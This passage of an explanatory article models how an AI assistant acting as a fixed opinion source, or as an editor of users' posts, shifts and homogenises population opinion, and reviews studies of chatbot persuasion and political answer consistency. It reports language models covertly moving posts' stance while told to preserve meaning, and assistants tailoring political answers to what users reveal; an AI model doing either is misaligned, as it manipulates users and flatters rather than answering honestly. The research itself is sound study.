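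The result that peers make no difference to the average requires a and c to stay in the same ratio. If people follow the assistant in 5 percent of their reconsiderations, have no peers, and consult their private views the other 95 percent of the time, the average is 52.5 percent, with p = 1 and q = 0.5 as before. If they instead copy peers 90 percent of the time and consult their private views only 5 percent of the time, the average rises to 75 percent, because conversation has replaced much of the private reflection that would have limited the assistant's influence. Whether talking to others increases an assistant's influence therefore depends partly on what people would have done instead.

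Tsirtsis and colleagues show that when an AI system rewrites the messages people send each other, a small bias in the rewriting can grow as messages pass through a network. The same arithmetic explains this. Suppose people give 30 percent of the weight to their original opinion and 70 percent to others' messages, and the AI's fixed point makes up 20 percent of each message. Then c = 0.3, a = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and b = 0.56. If the original opinions average 0.4 and the AI's fixed point is 0.7, rewriting everyone's opinion once moves the average by 0.06. In the long run, the average moves by a/(a + c) × 0.3, or about 0.095.

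Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that if people are equally attached to their original opinions and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift exceeds the one-off shift under a condition that amounts to *b* > *c*. In their simulations on a real Twitter network, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large. But if users stopped messaging each other, *a* would fall to zero, while an assistant they consult privately would keep its influence.

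### Why isolated users become more alike

So far, everyone has had the same q. Now let private views differ. An isolated user with private view qᵢ has a leaning of

(ap + cqᵢ) / (a + c)

The part of a user's leaning that comes from the assistant is the same for everyone, so users differ only in the private part, which has weight c/(a + c). The standard deviation of leanings is therefore c/(a + c) times what it would be without the assistant.

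The table applies this to two equal camps whose private views are "yes" with probability 0.2 and 0.8.

| Ratio of a to c | Leanings if p = 0.5 | Leanings if p = 1 | Spread in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 0.28 and 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.73 and 0.93 | 0.10 |
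| 9 to 1 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.92 and 0.98 | 0.03 |

An assistant that gives both answers equally often narrows the spread by the same amount as one that always answers "yes". The value of p determines where users' opinions gather, and the ratio of a to c determines how closely. An assistant could therefore be balanced on average and still make its users' opinions more alike. Checking only for a shift in the average would not reveal this.

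If users make up their minds independently, the chance that two random users agree depends only on the average opinion. With p = 0.5, the average never moves, so the chance stays at 50 percent in every row of the table. With p = 1, the average shifts, and the chance rises from 50 percent to 62.5 percent at a ratio of 1 to 1 and to about 90 percent at 9 to 1.

This effect does not depend on a network, chains of copying or the number of users, so it can occur with just two people who have never met. It requires the assistant to have the same p for both camps. If the assistant's answers matched each user's private view, so that p was 0.2 for one camp and 0.8 for the other, the leanings would not change.

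It also requires people to follow the assistant to a similar extent. Suppose everyone's private view is evenly balanced, so all leanings start at 0.5. If half the population starts consulting an assistant that always answers "yes", with a = c, their leanings rise to 0.75 while the others stay at 0.5. The spread grows from zero to 0.125, so an assistant that only some people use can make a population's leanings less alike.

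### What talk between users adds

Conversation narrows the spread of leanings further. In a fully connected population, a user's leaning is ap + bx + cqᵢ, where x is the population average. The assistant's term, ap, and the peers' term, bx, are the same for everybody, so the private view qᵢ has a weight of c, instead of the c/(a + c) it has when users are isolated. With a = c = 0.05 and b = 0.9, the two camps from the table have a spread of 0.15 if users are isolated and 0.015 if they talk.

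Peers cause most of that narrowing. If users redistributed the assistant's 5 percent weight between peers and private views in proportion to their existing weights, the spread would be 0.0158 instead of 0.015, so the assistant reduces it by only about a twentieth. In such a population, an assistant mainly moves the average, because conversation has already brought people's opinions closer together. Its direct effect on the spread is easier to see among people who rarely discuss the question.

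Conversation also makes the population's average opinion less steady. Braha and de Aguiar and Ramos and colleagues both give the variance of the "yes" share when n zealots, for both sides together, influence N voters:

variance = [x(1 − x)/N] × [(N + n)/(n + 1)]

The first factor is the variance for N people who decide independently. The second is the extra variation from copying. For the 1,000 users with an average of 75 percent and n = 111, the second factor is about 10, so the share has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for isolated users. In general, the second factor is close to 1/(a + c), so the more people rely on each other, the further the share can drift by chance from its long-run average.

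For these users, who all have the same private view, copying raises the chance that two of them agree only slightly, from 62.5 percent to about 62.8 percent. Swings of a few points are too small to increase agreement much.

In a large population the swings almost disappear, because the assistant and the private views are equivalent to a number of zealots that grows with the number of users. With ten million users and the same a, b and c, the standard deviation is about 0.04 points. Real electorates swing much more, and Gsänger and colleagues found this weakness in models where the number of zealots grows with the population. The model with a, b and c is therefore a better guide to averages than to swings in a large country, where events that move many people at once probably matter more.

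Braha and de Aguiar use the second factor in the formula as an index of how much voters influence each other. They estimate it from the spread of county results in American presidential elections from 1920 to 2012, using one pair of fixed-node totals for all the counties in a state in each election. In 95 percent of cases, a statistical test did not reject the predicted bell curve. The index was markedly higher from 1984 on. They interpret the rise as voters influencing each other more as party loyalties weakened.

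As with the other fits to elections, voters who never influence each other could produce the same pattern, for instance if each county had a popular radio station with its own politics. An assistant that gave the whole country the same answer would shift opinion in all counties together, so the index might not register its influence at all.

Third, conversation carries the assistant's influence to people who don't use it. Suppose half the population consults an assistant that always answers "yes", all private views are evenly balanced, and users have a = c = 0.05. Non-users could plausibly either consult their private views more often than users do or copy their peers more often.

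| Situation | Users at "yes" | Non-users at "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody talks | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Everyone talks; non-users have b = 0.9, c = 0.1 | 63.75% | 61.25% | 62.5% |
| Everyone talks; non-users have b = 0.95, c = 0.05 | 67.5% | 65.8% | 66.7% |

When non-users rely more on their private views, conversation leaves the average at 62.5 percent but spreads the shift almost evenly between users and non-users. Non-users move by 11.25 points, while users move less than they would without conversation because non-users influence them too.

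If non-users copy peers more often instead, the average rises, because the population as a whole returns to its private views less often. Khalil and colleagues assume this in a model where zealots can influence only part of the population. People the zealots can't reach copy ordinary voters whenever others might have copied a zealot.

The table also shows that comparing users with non-users can mislead. Where nobody talks, the two groups differ by 25 points. Where people talk and the population's average opinion is the same as without conversation, they differ by only 2.5. A researcher who took this smaller gap as the assistant's effect would find only a tenth of its effect on an isolated user. How strongly conversation spreads opinions also depends on the copying rule, and rules under which people follow majorities can block or increase an assistant's influence.

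### Separate answers, or one answer for everyone

An assistant with p = 0.5 could choose an answer at random for each user, or choose one at random and give it to everyone, like the assistant with one shared daily answer. A user who asked only once could not tell which method the assistant used.

Among 1,000 isolated users with a = c and p = q = 0.5, opinions are independent if everyone gets a separate answer. The "yes" share then stays within a few points of 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If everyone gets the same answer and it doesn't change for a long time, each user holds that answer with probability 1/2 and their private view otherwise, so the "yes" share is about 75 percent when the answer is "yes" and 25 percent when it is "no". These swings would be just as large in a country of ten million, and they are far larger than the 5 points that peer copying alone would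 produce among the 1,000 users with b = 0.9.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the general formula. In its model, voters follow a single choice by an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If the leader and the voters are equally likely to choose "yes", the correlation between any two voters is π². For isolated users and a long-lasting answer, π = a/(a + c), so the correlation is 1/4 when a = c. Two random users then agree 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Every user's leaning is still 0.5, so the increase comes only from the shared answer.

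Caligiuri and Galla studied influencers that all switch sides together at random moments. In a large population, the distribution of opinion has two peaks, one near each side's preferred outcome, if the influencers switch more slowly than the population responds. "A long time" therefore means that the source keeps one answer for more than about 1/(a + c) rounds on average, or ten rounds if a = c = 0.05. If the answer changes much faster, users' opinions at any moment come from many different answers, which largely average out.

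They also simulated twenty influencers that switched independently, and a population of 200 stayed around an even split at every switching speed they tried. These influencers had only a fifth of the total strength relative to the population, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests why one source that changes its answer can be more disruptive than many that change theirs separately.

Even an outside influence that favours neither side can bring a population to consensus sooner. In *Voter Models and External Influence*, Majmudar, Krone and colleagues (2018) added shocks to a voter model, each of which switches a random number of people to one opinion. In a simulation with 625 people on a grid, shocks came about once every ten rounds and were equally likely to favour either opinion. They shortened the time to consensus considerably, but less when people switched only after enough of their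 neighbours disagreed with them.

Noise has the opposite effect in the model of Khalil and colleagues, where random changes of opinion keep the population from settling on consensus. Each person in that model changes independently, so the effects largely cancel, whereas random changes that many people make together can move the population all the way to one side.

On a question with a correct answer, a shared answer also makes users right or wrong together. If 1,001 isolated users would each be right 60 percent of the time without help, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is practically certain to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, states that large groups of independent voters who are each more often right than wrong almost always reach the correct majority decision.

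Now give them an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, and let a = c:

| Situation | Each user is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | almost always |
| Assistant with a separate answer for each user | 75% | almost always |
| Assistant with one answer for everyone | 75% | 90% |

When the assistant gives everyone the same wrong answer, only the 30 percent of users who keep a correct private view are right. The majority can therefore be no more reliable than the assistant, even though each user has become more accurate. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) traces this limit to work by Boland and colleagues in 1989, who showed that a single very influential source can cap a group's accuracy no matter how many people join it.

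The cap appears only if users follow the assistant often enough. When the assistant is wrong, a user is right with probability 0.6 × c/(a + c). This probability falls below one half once a/(a + c) exceeds 1/6, meaning users follow the assistant more than once for every five times they return to their own views. A theorem that Karge restates in terms of correlation gives the same threshold. Below this threshold, a large enough group would reach the right majority decision even if the assistant were always wrong. Where users and the assistant are equally accurate, the threshold corresponds to a correlation between users of only 1/36, or about 0.03.

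## When does talk between users strengthen or block the source?

Talk between users leaves the average opinion unchanged only when people simply copy each other, so that hearing one person is enough to change a mind. Many people are harder to persuade. They may want to hear an opinion more than once, or they may ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own. In these cases, conversation can spread a source's opinion to people the source could never reach directly, but it can also keep almost everyone from adopting it.

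### When hearing an opinion once is not enough

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a model in which a person can hold "yes", "no" or both. Each update has three steps:

1. Pick a speaker at random, and one of the speaker's contacts as the listener.
2. The speaker voices an opinion. A speaker who holds both picks one of them at random.
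3. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it and now holds both.

Suppose Dina holds "no" and hears "yes". She now holds both. If she hears "yes" again, she drops "no", but if she hears "no" first, she drops "yes". In a population where nearly everyone says "no", she will usually drop "yes".

Some people are committed to "yes" and never change, and everyone else starts at "no". The outcome in a fully connected population depends on whether more than 9.8 percent of people are committed.

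| Committed share | Long-lasting state | Time until everyone holds "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% still hold only "no" | grows exponentially with population size |
| Just under 9.8% | 65% still hold only "no" | grows exponentially, but more slowly |
| Above 9.8% | none, everyone soon holds "yes" | grows with the logarithm of population size |

Below the tipping point, doubling the population roughly squares the time to consensus, so in any large population the "no" majority is practically permanent, while above it, doubling the population only adds a fixed amount of time. The plain voter model has no such tipping point, so 100 zealots could win over a town of 10,000, but under this rule they would achieve almost nothing.

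The tipping point also occurs in populations that aren't fully connected. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, random networks in which people had few contacts tipped with a slightly smaller share of committed people than a fully connected population needed. They also note that the American civil-rights movement rose soon after African Americans passed 10 percent of the population. The parallel is weak because the size of an ethnic group is not the number of people committed to a cause.

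Unlike the members of a committed minority, an assistant isn't one of the people users meet. Suppose that each time a user listens to someone, it is the assistant with probability a and a random peer otherwise. The assistant always answers "yes", and users have no private view to return to. With this change, the tipping point in the model's equations is a = 0.11, close to the original figure.

When a is 0.05, conversation between users blocks an assistant that would eventually win over each of them separately. If the users talk to each other, about 94 percent continue to hold only "no". If they hear only the assistant, and hear it equally often, nobody pulls them back toward "no" between its answers, so half of them hold only "yes" after 34 rounds and 90 percent after 78.

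Above the tipping point, talk between users strengthens the assistant's influence instead of blocking it. When a = 0.15 and nearly everyone holds "yes", the few people who still hold only "no" hear "yes" from almost everyone, and their number halves every 0.7 rounds, compared with every 4.6 rounds among isolated users. The effect of talk therefore depends on how often people listen to the assistant, and near the tipping point a small change in a can reverse it.

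### A tipping point among real people

In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues looked for a tipping point among real people in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They divided 194 participants into ten online groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. The pair earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name.

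The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name and made up between 15 and 35 percent of a group. Most of the group switched to the new name when confederates reached about a quarter of it, but the old name survived when there were fewer.

The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist outside simulations and that the threshold can be well below half. The 25 percent threshold is less likely to apply to political opinions. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and were paid to agree, while someone with a view on abortion has reasons to keep it and isn't paid to agree with a stranger. The experiment also provides little evidence about an assistant that people consult alone. Participants had reason to adopt the new name because other members might use it in the next round, but a private answer from an assistant gives no such reason.

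### Turning to the source when friends disagree

People might consult an assistant mainly to settle an argument. Azhari and Muslim (2023), in *The external field effect on the opinion formation*, simulated a similar situation with mass media as the source. They used a version of the "q-voter model", in which q is the number of people who must agree before they can persuade someone (unrelated to the q that describes private views), and set q to five. A person looks at five randomly chosen others and adopts their opinion if all five agree. If they don't, the person follows the source with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps the old opinion.

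The source always favoured "yes", which only 1 percent of the 10,000 people held at the start. Every simulated population still ended up agreeing completely with the source when the probability of following it was about 0.21 or higher.

A short calculation gives nearly the same threshold. When a small share x of users hold "yes", a group of five includes one of them with probability about 5x. A "no" holder who meets such a group follows the source with probability r, so "yes" gains about 5rx. A "yes" holder almost always meets five people who say "no" and switches, so "yes" loses about x. "Yes" therefore grows if 5r is greater than 1, or r is above 0.2. With a weaker source, the outcome depends on the starting share. At r = 0.1, "yes" won in the simulations only if more than about 26 percent held it at the start.

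Azhari and Muslim contrast this with a majority rule, where two people adopt the majority opinion of four others and turn to the source only if the four are evenly split. Under that rule, no probability of following the source, not even 1, guaranteed that it would win from a 1 percent start, because people rarely consult it. When 1 percent of people hold "yes", four random people split two against two only about six times in 10,000, while five random people include at least one dissenter about 490 times in 10,000.

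Under both rules, a source has no influence on a population that already agrees. If everyone holds "no", nobody encounters a disagreement that would lead them to ask the source. An assistant that people used only to settle disputes would not change this consensus, however persuasive it was.

### Friends who know each other

In the models so far, people can meet anyone. Van Santen, Ryckebusch and Rocha (2024), in *Social clustering reinforces external influence on the majority opinion model*, placed 1,000 people on networks with about ten contacts each. Their people feel peers and the source at the same time, instead of following one or the other. The source has a strength E between 0 and 1, and α is the weight people give it relative to their contacts:

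chance of adopting the source's opinion = (1 − α) × share of contacts who hold it + αE

chance of abandoning it = (1 − α) × share of contacts who oppose it − αE, or zero if this is negative

When α = 0.5 and E = 0.7, an opponent of the source with 40 percent of contacts in favour switches with probability 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. A supporter with 60 percent of contacts against stays, because 0.30 − 0.35 is negative. Although the peer part of the rule is ordinary copying, the source's influence keeps supporters from leaving until more than 70 percent of their contacts disagree.

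The source did better on networks where people's contacts tend to know each other. Having about 9 percent of the possible links between a person's contacts, compared with 1 percent on a purely random network, was enough to help, and 35 percent helped more. Van Santen and colleagues explain that friends in a close circle reinforce one another, so a small push from outside grows. Hubs made the source less effective. A hub is slow to move because its contacts seldom all agree, and many people with few contacts depend on it.

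In a second version of the model, the source influences only its opponents. This can backfire, because supporters feel the full pressure of their contacts, while opponents give some of that weight to the source instead. In a fully connected population, switching in the two directions balances when the share of supporters equals the source's strength, E, so a source with a strength of 0.3 ends up with 30 percent support even if it started with half. The simulations on networks also produced majorities against a weak source. An assistant that opponents consult and supporters don't might be in this position, but only if consulting it makes opponents give less weight to their friends.

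### When the source is too far away to be heard

In bounded-confidence models, opinions are numbers between 0 and 1, and people ignore views that differ from their own by more than a fixed tolerance. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version, everyone moves in each round to the average of all opinions within their tolerance. People end up agreeing if the tolerance is wide, but split into clusters that ignore each other if it is narrow.

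Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI "oracle" that answers questions by averaging everyone's current opinion. The oracle isn't a committed source, because its answer changes as users' opinions change, but the simulation results depend heavily on whether people listen to an answer they dislike.

When all 500 simulated people always took the oracle into account, they always reached agreement, even if its answer made up only 1 percent of each new opinion. At that weight, once two clusters have formed, each round multiplies the distance between them by 0.99. Clusters that start 0.4 apart are within a tolerance of 0.08 after about 160 rounds, and then merge. When people listened to the oracle only if its answer was within their tolerance, separate clusters usually survived, much as they did with no oracle. But when people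 were fairly tolerant and gave the oracle little weight, it moved opinions slowly enough for groups to absorb others on the way, and in some runs only one cluster remained.

If everyone gives a committed source a fixed weight in every round, all opinions end at its position, whether or not people talk to each other. But if people dismiss the source when it is too far from their own view, conversation may be the only way to bring their opinions close enough for it to influence them.

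The order of events then matters. Suppose the source is at 0.80, Ben is at 0.70, Ana is at 0.54, and the tolerance is 0.2. When two people who can hear each other talk, both move to the midpoint between them. Someone who hears the source moves halfway toward it. Ana is too far from the source to hear it.

- If Ben and Ana talk first, both move to 0.62. The source is now 0.18 away, and both can hear it.
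- If Ben consults the source first, he moves to 0.75. He is then 0.21 from Ana, so she can no longer hear him or the source.

A source that reaches Ben too often thus cuts Ana off from the one person who might have moved her closer to its view. In *Opinion dynamics: models, extensions and external effects*, Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues review simulations in which this happens to whole populations. When a fairly moderate message was too far from some people's opinions to influence them directly, everyone came to agree with it only if people talked enough between broadcasts. When the message was extreme and people responded only to views close to their own, the broadcasts had to be neither too frequent nor too rare. In a related model, a mild message drew people towards it, while a strong one produced a growing number of opposed clusters.

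Rodrigo also gave some people direct evidence about a true value of 0.8. When only a few had such evidence and gave it great weight, they moved to the truth so quickly that the others did not follow. An oracle that everybody consulted could prevent this. With only 5 percent of people informed, the whole population could reach the truth if it gave the oracle enough weight. But when everyone had weak evidence, a heavily weighted oracle slowed their approach to the truth, contrary to what Rodrigo expected. People first gathered around the oracle's average and then moved slowly toward the truth together. Having the oracle average only informed people's opinions made little difference to how close the population came to the truth.

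These results come from five runs for each combination of settings, using an oracle that only averages its users' opinions. An AI assistant could also make errors that are not present in that average.

### Why a stronger source can leave more cultures

Robert Axelrod's model of culture produces the most surprising case of blocking. Each person has one of several possible values for each cultural feature, such as language, religion or taste in music. Neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree, so neighbours who agree on none never interact. When two neighbours do interact, one copies the other on a feature where they differ.

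In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci added a source with its own fixed list of features. There were ten features, each with 35 possible values. Whenever one of the 2,500 people became active, they turned to the source with a set probability and otherwise to a neighbour. Without the source, the population settled on a single culture, which could be any of them. When people rarely turned to the source, everyone adopted its culture. But when they turned to it more than about 5 percent of the time, several cultures survived, and their number grew as people turned to it more often.

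Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, found a simple reason. Anyone who shares no feature with the source is immune to it. With F features and k equally likely values for each, the share of such people at the start is

(1 − 1/k)^F

With five features of five values each, as in the simulations, 33 percent of people start with no feature in common with the source. With the ten features and 35 values of the earlier experiment, 75 percent do. If people could interact only with the source, those who share no feature with it would never change.

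Neighbours can help the source influence users it could not influence directly. Suppose Emil has nothing in common with the source, but his neighbour Dina shares one feature with him and another with the source. If Emil copies the feature Dina shares with the source, the source can influence him too. But if Dina consults the source often, she may copy its whole list before that happens and then have nothing in common with Emil either. A strong source reduces conversation and also converts intermediaries like Dina too quickly for them to pass on its features, just as it converted Ben.

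Counting cultures also overstates how much diversity survives. In every simulation by Peres and Fontanari, the largest group had adopted the source's culture and was bigger than all the others combined. The other groups averaged about three members. A curve fitted to their results implies that in a very large population that turns to the source 5 percent of the time, only about two people in a thousand are outside the largest group.

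This also changes the meaning of the 5 percent threshold. Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, had already argued that on a large enough grid even a tiny amount of media influence prevents complete uniformity. As the source weakens, however, the people it fails to reach become so few that the population is uniform for most purposes. But *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (2007) reports that a weak source makes people more alike when there are so many possible values that the population would stay fragmented without it.

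Since the effect depends on people who share nothing with the source, giving everyone something in common with it should remove the effect. *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field* (2008) does so by adding features on which the source agrees with every person. These represent mass media that offer something for all tastes and ages. If ε measures the weight of these extra features, the chance of interacting with the source becomes

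(number of ordinary features shared + ε) / (F + ε)

This is never zero. With three ordinary features and ε = 1, even someone who shares none of them has a one-in-four chance.

Rodríguez and Moreno (2010), in *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence*, use the same formula but let each person adopt the most common value among their own, the source's and those of similar enough neighbours. The population came close to a single culture when initial diversity was either low or very high. When diversity is very high, a person usually has no similar neighbours, so they pick at random between their own value and the source's, and eventually pick the source's. At intermediate diversity, the largest culture was noticeably smaller, probably because a few similar neighbours can outvote the source.

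An AI assistant probably resembles these variants more than the original. It can answer in the user's language, on a subject the user chose, and few people have nothing in common with it. The bounded-confidence models, in which users can reject a particular answer, are a better guide to when users would ignore it.

### When the AI edits what users tell each other

An AI system can also influence conversation between users by rewriting a post before others read it or by explaining the post to its readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested rewriting by giving nine language models from five families human-written posts and arguments about 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Text classifiers scored the stance of each text before and after rewriting, from 0 ("against") to 1 ("in favour").

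When Google's Gemma 3 edited social media posts to improve them, it made them more favourable on every topic tested except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The direction of these shifts was largely similar across model families, so users of rival products could still be influenced in much the same direction.

A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately (0.41) with how it edited posts about that topic. The models tended to express a favourable opinion of atheism when asked directly, yet edited posts against it. Testing only an assistant's answers can therefore miss how it changes other people's writing. However, classifiers produced these scores, and human readers might not notice the same shifts.

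Such editing is what makes the AI everyone's "invisible neighbor" in the opinion model. Let m be the fraction of the writer's opinion that each message keeps, and λ the users' stubbornness, meaning the weight they give to their original opinions. For equally stubborn users and evenly balanced influence, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that

long-run shift in the average = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

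The one-off shift is the change in the average if the AI edits everyone's original opinion once. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the factor multiplying this shift is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. If original opinions average 0.4 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7, a single edit moves the average message by 0.03. Users' average opinion is 0.021 above its starting point after the first round and 0.034 above it after the second, because the AI edits messages that already contain its earlier influence. It settles 0.057 above its starting point.

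This factor compares repeated exposure with a single edit, not people in a network with isolated people. The shift grows because the editing is repeated. Someone who started at 0.4 and talked to nobody, but kept rereading their own edited posts and gave them the same weight, would also move by 0.057 in the long run.

The same caution applies to the factor of 8.9 from the Twitter simulations. In those runs, 60 percent of about 80,000 users let Gemma 3 edit their posts about abortion. The shift was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side, and it grew as users became less stubborn. The formula can give factors this large without any unusual network. With m = 0.9, the factor approaches 10 as stubbornness falls toward zero.

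When everyone reads messages from everyone else, the AI's editing changes the average opinion but not how much opinions differ. All users read the same mixture of messages, so the only differences between their opinions come from their starting points, which keep the weight λ with or without the AI.

An AI that edits messages in two separate communities can bring their opinions closer together, even if the communities never exchange a message. For example, two such communities with average original opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 stay 0.4 apart without the AI. If the same AI edits the messages in both, with λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the distance shrinks to about 0.32.

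### Simulated discussions with an assistant

All these models represent an exchange of views with a simple formula. Grisold and Schneider instead had language models play people discussing a controversial statement, such as that parents should be allowed to genetically modify their unborn children. They report 50,000 group discussions, but the design they describe would produce 50,000 for each of the three language models, or 150,000 in all.

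Each simulated person had a profile, with details such as age, religion and politics, and rated the statement on a five-point scale with a short explanation. Over seven rounds, people read a contact's rating and explanation and, in most versions, an assistant's as well. They remembered their last four exchanges. Some groups had four very similar people, and others had seven people with more varied views. The researchers told the assistant to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and gave it the user's profile, the user's latest answer or no information about the user.

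They measured how far the final average rating differed from that of the same discussion without an assistant:

| Assistant's instructions | Varied groups | Similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, no information about the user | 0.069 | 0.123 |
| Disagree, no information about the user | 0.123 | 0.128 |

A neutral assistant had nearly twice the effect among similar people as in varied groups. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded groups talk themselves into stronger views, and that a neutral voice interrupts this. In varied groups, people already hear other opinions from each other. An assistant that took a side had more influence when it knew the user's profile. In varied groups, this knowledge raised the effect of a disagreeing assistant from 0.123 to 0.211.

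These effects are small on a scale from 1 to 5. Chance alone would also produce some of them, because the measure ignores the direction of a difference and two runs of the same discussion would rarely end with identical averages. The similar groups were also smaller than the varied ones, so group size may explain part of the contrast. The measure tracks the average rating, so it can't show whether people in a group came to agree more.

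The larger problem is that the participants were simulated by language models, not real people. Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that language models can flatten the differences between social groups and distort the results of experiments on humans. The three models they used broadly agreed on which kinds of assistant had the most influence, but their results on individual statements correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so which opinions moved depended heavily on which model simulated the people.

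A simulated person also cannot skip the assistant's answer, because the answer is part of the text from which the model produces its next reply. Language models tend to produce replies that agree with the text they have just been given. Real users can skim, forget or distrust an answer, so a simulation of this kind could easily overstate how far they follow it. The findings are best used as hypotheses for later studies, which is how the researchers present them.

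## Does an AI assistant give every user the same unmoving opinion?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the assistant answers "yes" with the same probability p for every user and at all times. Tests of real assistants show that this is accurate for some questions, such as whether humans are warming the climate, but not for others, such as abortion, where the answer depends a good deal on what the user has already said.

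### How far a chatbot moves during a conversation

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of both sides before and after a debate. They recruited 266 American adults and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. One group read a single statement against their own view and could search the web. A second group spent at least ten minutes arguing with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to oppose the participant's view. A third group did the same with a personalised version, which had the participant's age, occupation, general attitudes and written opinion on the topic.

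The table gives the average change in either direction, on a five-point scale.

| Group | Change in the person's opinion | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who only read a statement shifted their opinions by 0.75 points, so most of the change in people's opinions did not come from conversation. Arguing with a chatbot added 0.12 points in the standard group and 0.18 in the personalised group, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The chatbots shifted much further than the people did. The distance between person and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, and in most conversations where it shrank, the chatbot accounted for most of the change.

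Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation made both the people and the chatbot shift their opinions more. The evidence is good for the chatbot but weak for the people, whose averages in the personalised and standard groups differ by only 0.06 points. However, six people in the personalised group moved so far that they swapped positions with the chatbot, compared with one in the standard group.

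The experiment can't show that participants persuaded the chatbot. GPT-4o began near one end of the scale because of its instructions, and on average it ended near neutral, not on the participant's side. The instructions may have had less effect as the conversation grew longer. A chatbot that started out neutral, or on the participant's side, would have helped distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

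Either way, the change in the assistant's opinion ends with the conversation, so it does little to stop the assistant from being a fixed source for the population as a whole. It does make the opinions users hear less alike, because by the end of a conversation each user has heard something closer to their own view.

### Repeated questions and new versions

Users who ask a question in exactly the same words usually get the same answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models questions on ten contested topics and repeated many of the questions five times. When the models had to choose from fixed options, the rate of contradictions between runs was at most 8.7 percent for nine of the models. For the tenth, Qwen 3.6 27B, it reached 17 percent.

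For a given wording, then, p is usually close to 0 or 1, so an assistant comes closer to giving all users one shared answer than to drawing a separate answer for each.

A new version of an assistant can change the answer for everybody at once. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held the same scripted conversations about abortion with two releases of xAI's Grok, one in February 2026 and the other in July. He scored each answer that took a position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The older release, Grok 3, averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 gave the same users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, and still gave conservatives conservative answers.

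An ordinary bias score would not have shown most of this change, because the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72 overall if refusals count as 5. Grok 3 refused so often that its scores come from a minority of the conversations, and Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

Whether a source that changes every few months counts as fixed depends on how often people reconsider their opinions. With a = c = 0.05, opinions adjust to a new answer in about ten rounds. People who reconsider daily would adjust within a couple of weeks, long before the assistant's next release. People who reconsider their views on abortion once a month would need most of a year, and the assistant might have changed again by then.

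A release like Grok 4.3 also provides the kind of switch that was missing from the French retweets and the election results. Nobody can now repeat the test on Grok 3, because xAI has withdrawn it, but a researcher could follow Grok's users through a similar change and see whether their opinions changed too.

### Wording and language

People on opposite sides of an issue rarely ask about it in the same words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models' answers moved toward the side associated with the wording by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building opposing assumptions into the questions, such as that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy, made a difference of 1.14 points. Those questions were not otherwise identical,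 so part of this difference may come from models agreeing with the assumption itself.

Changing the terms seldom changed which side a model took. It did so in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. When the closed models wrote free answers, which is closer to ordinary use, the figure was 1.2 percent. In everyday use, wording probably changes how strongly a popular assistant supports a position more often than which position it supports. But a user who has revealed nothing else may still get an answer more favorable to their side by using that side's vocabulary.

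An assistant may answer a question in one language and refuse it in another. In a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19 percent of those asked in English. In a bilingual country, the two language groups could therefore get different responses from the same assistant.

### What changes when the assistant knows the user's politics

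Timoneda's main experiment tested six assistants in 7,500 conversations. The scripted users were identical except for their opinions, which they revealed over several turns of small talk. They then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies and agreed on how to classify 94 percent of them.

The table shows the average scores for one of the six, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when it took a position.

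| Subject (scored from 0 to 10) | User at one end | User at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple on pizza | 3.4 (dislikes it) | about 8.5 (likes it) |
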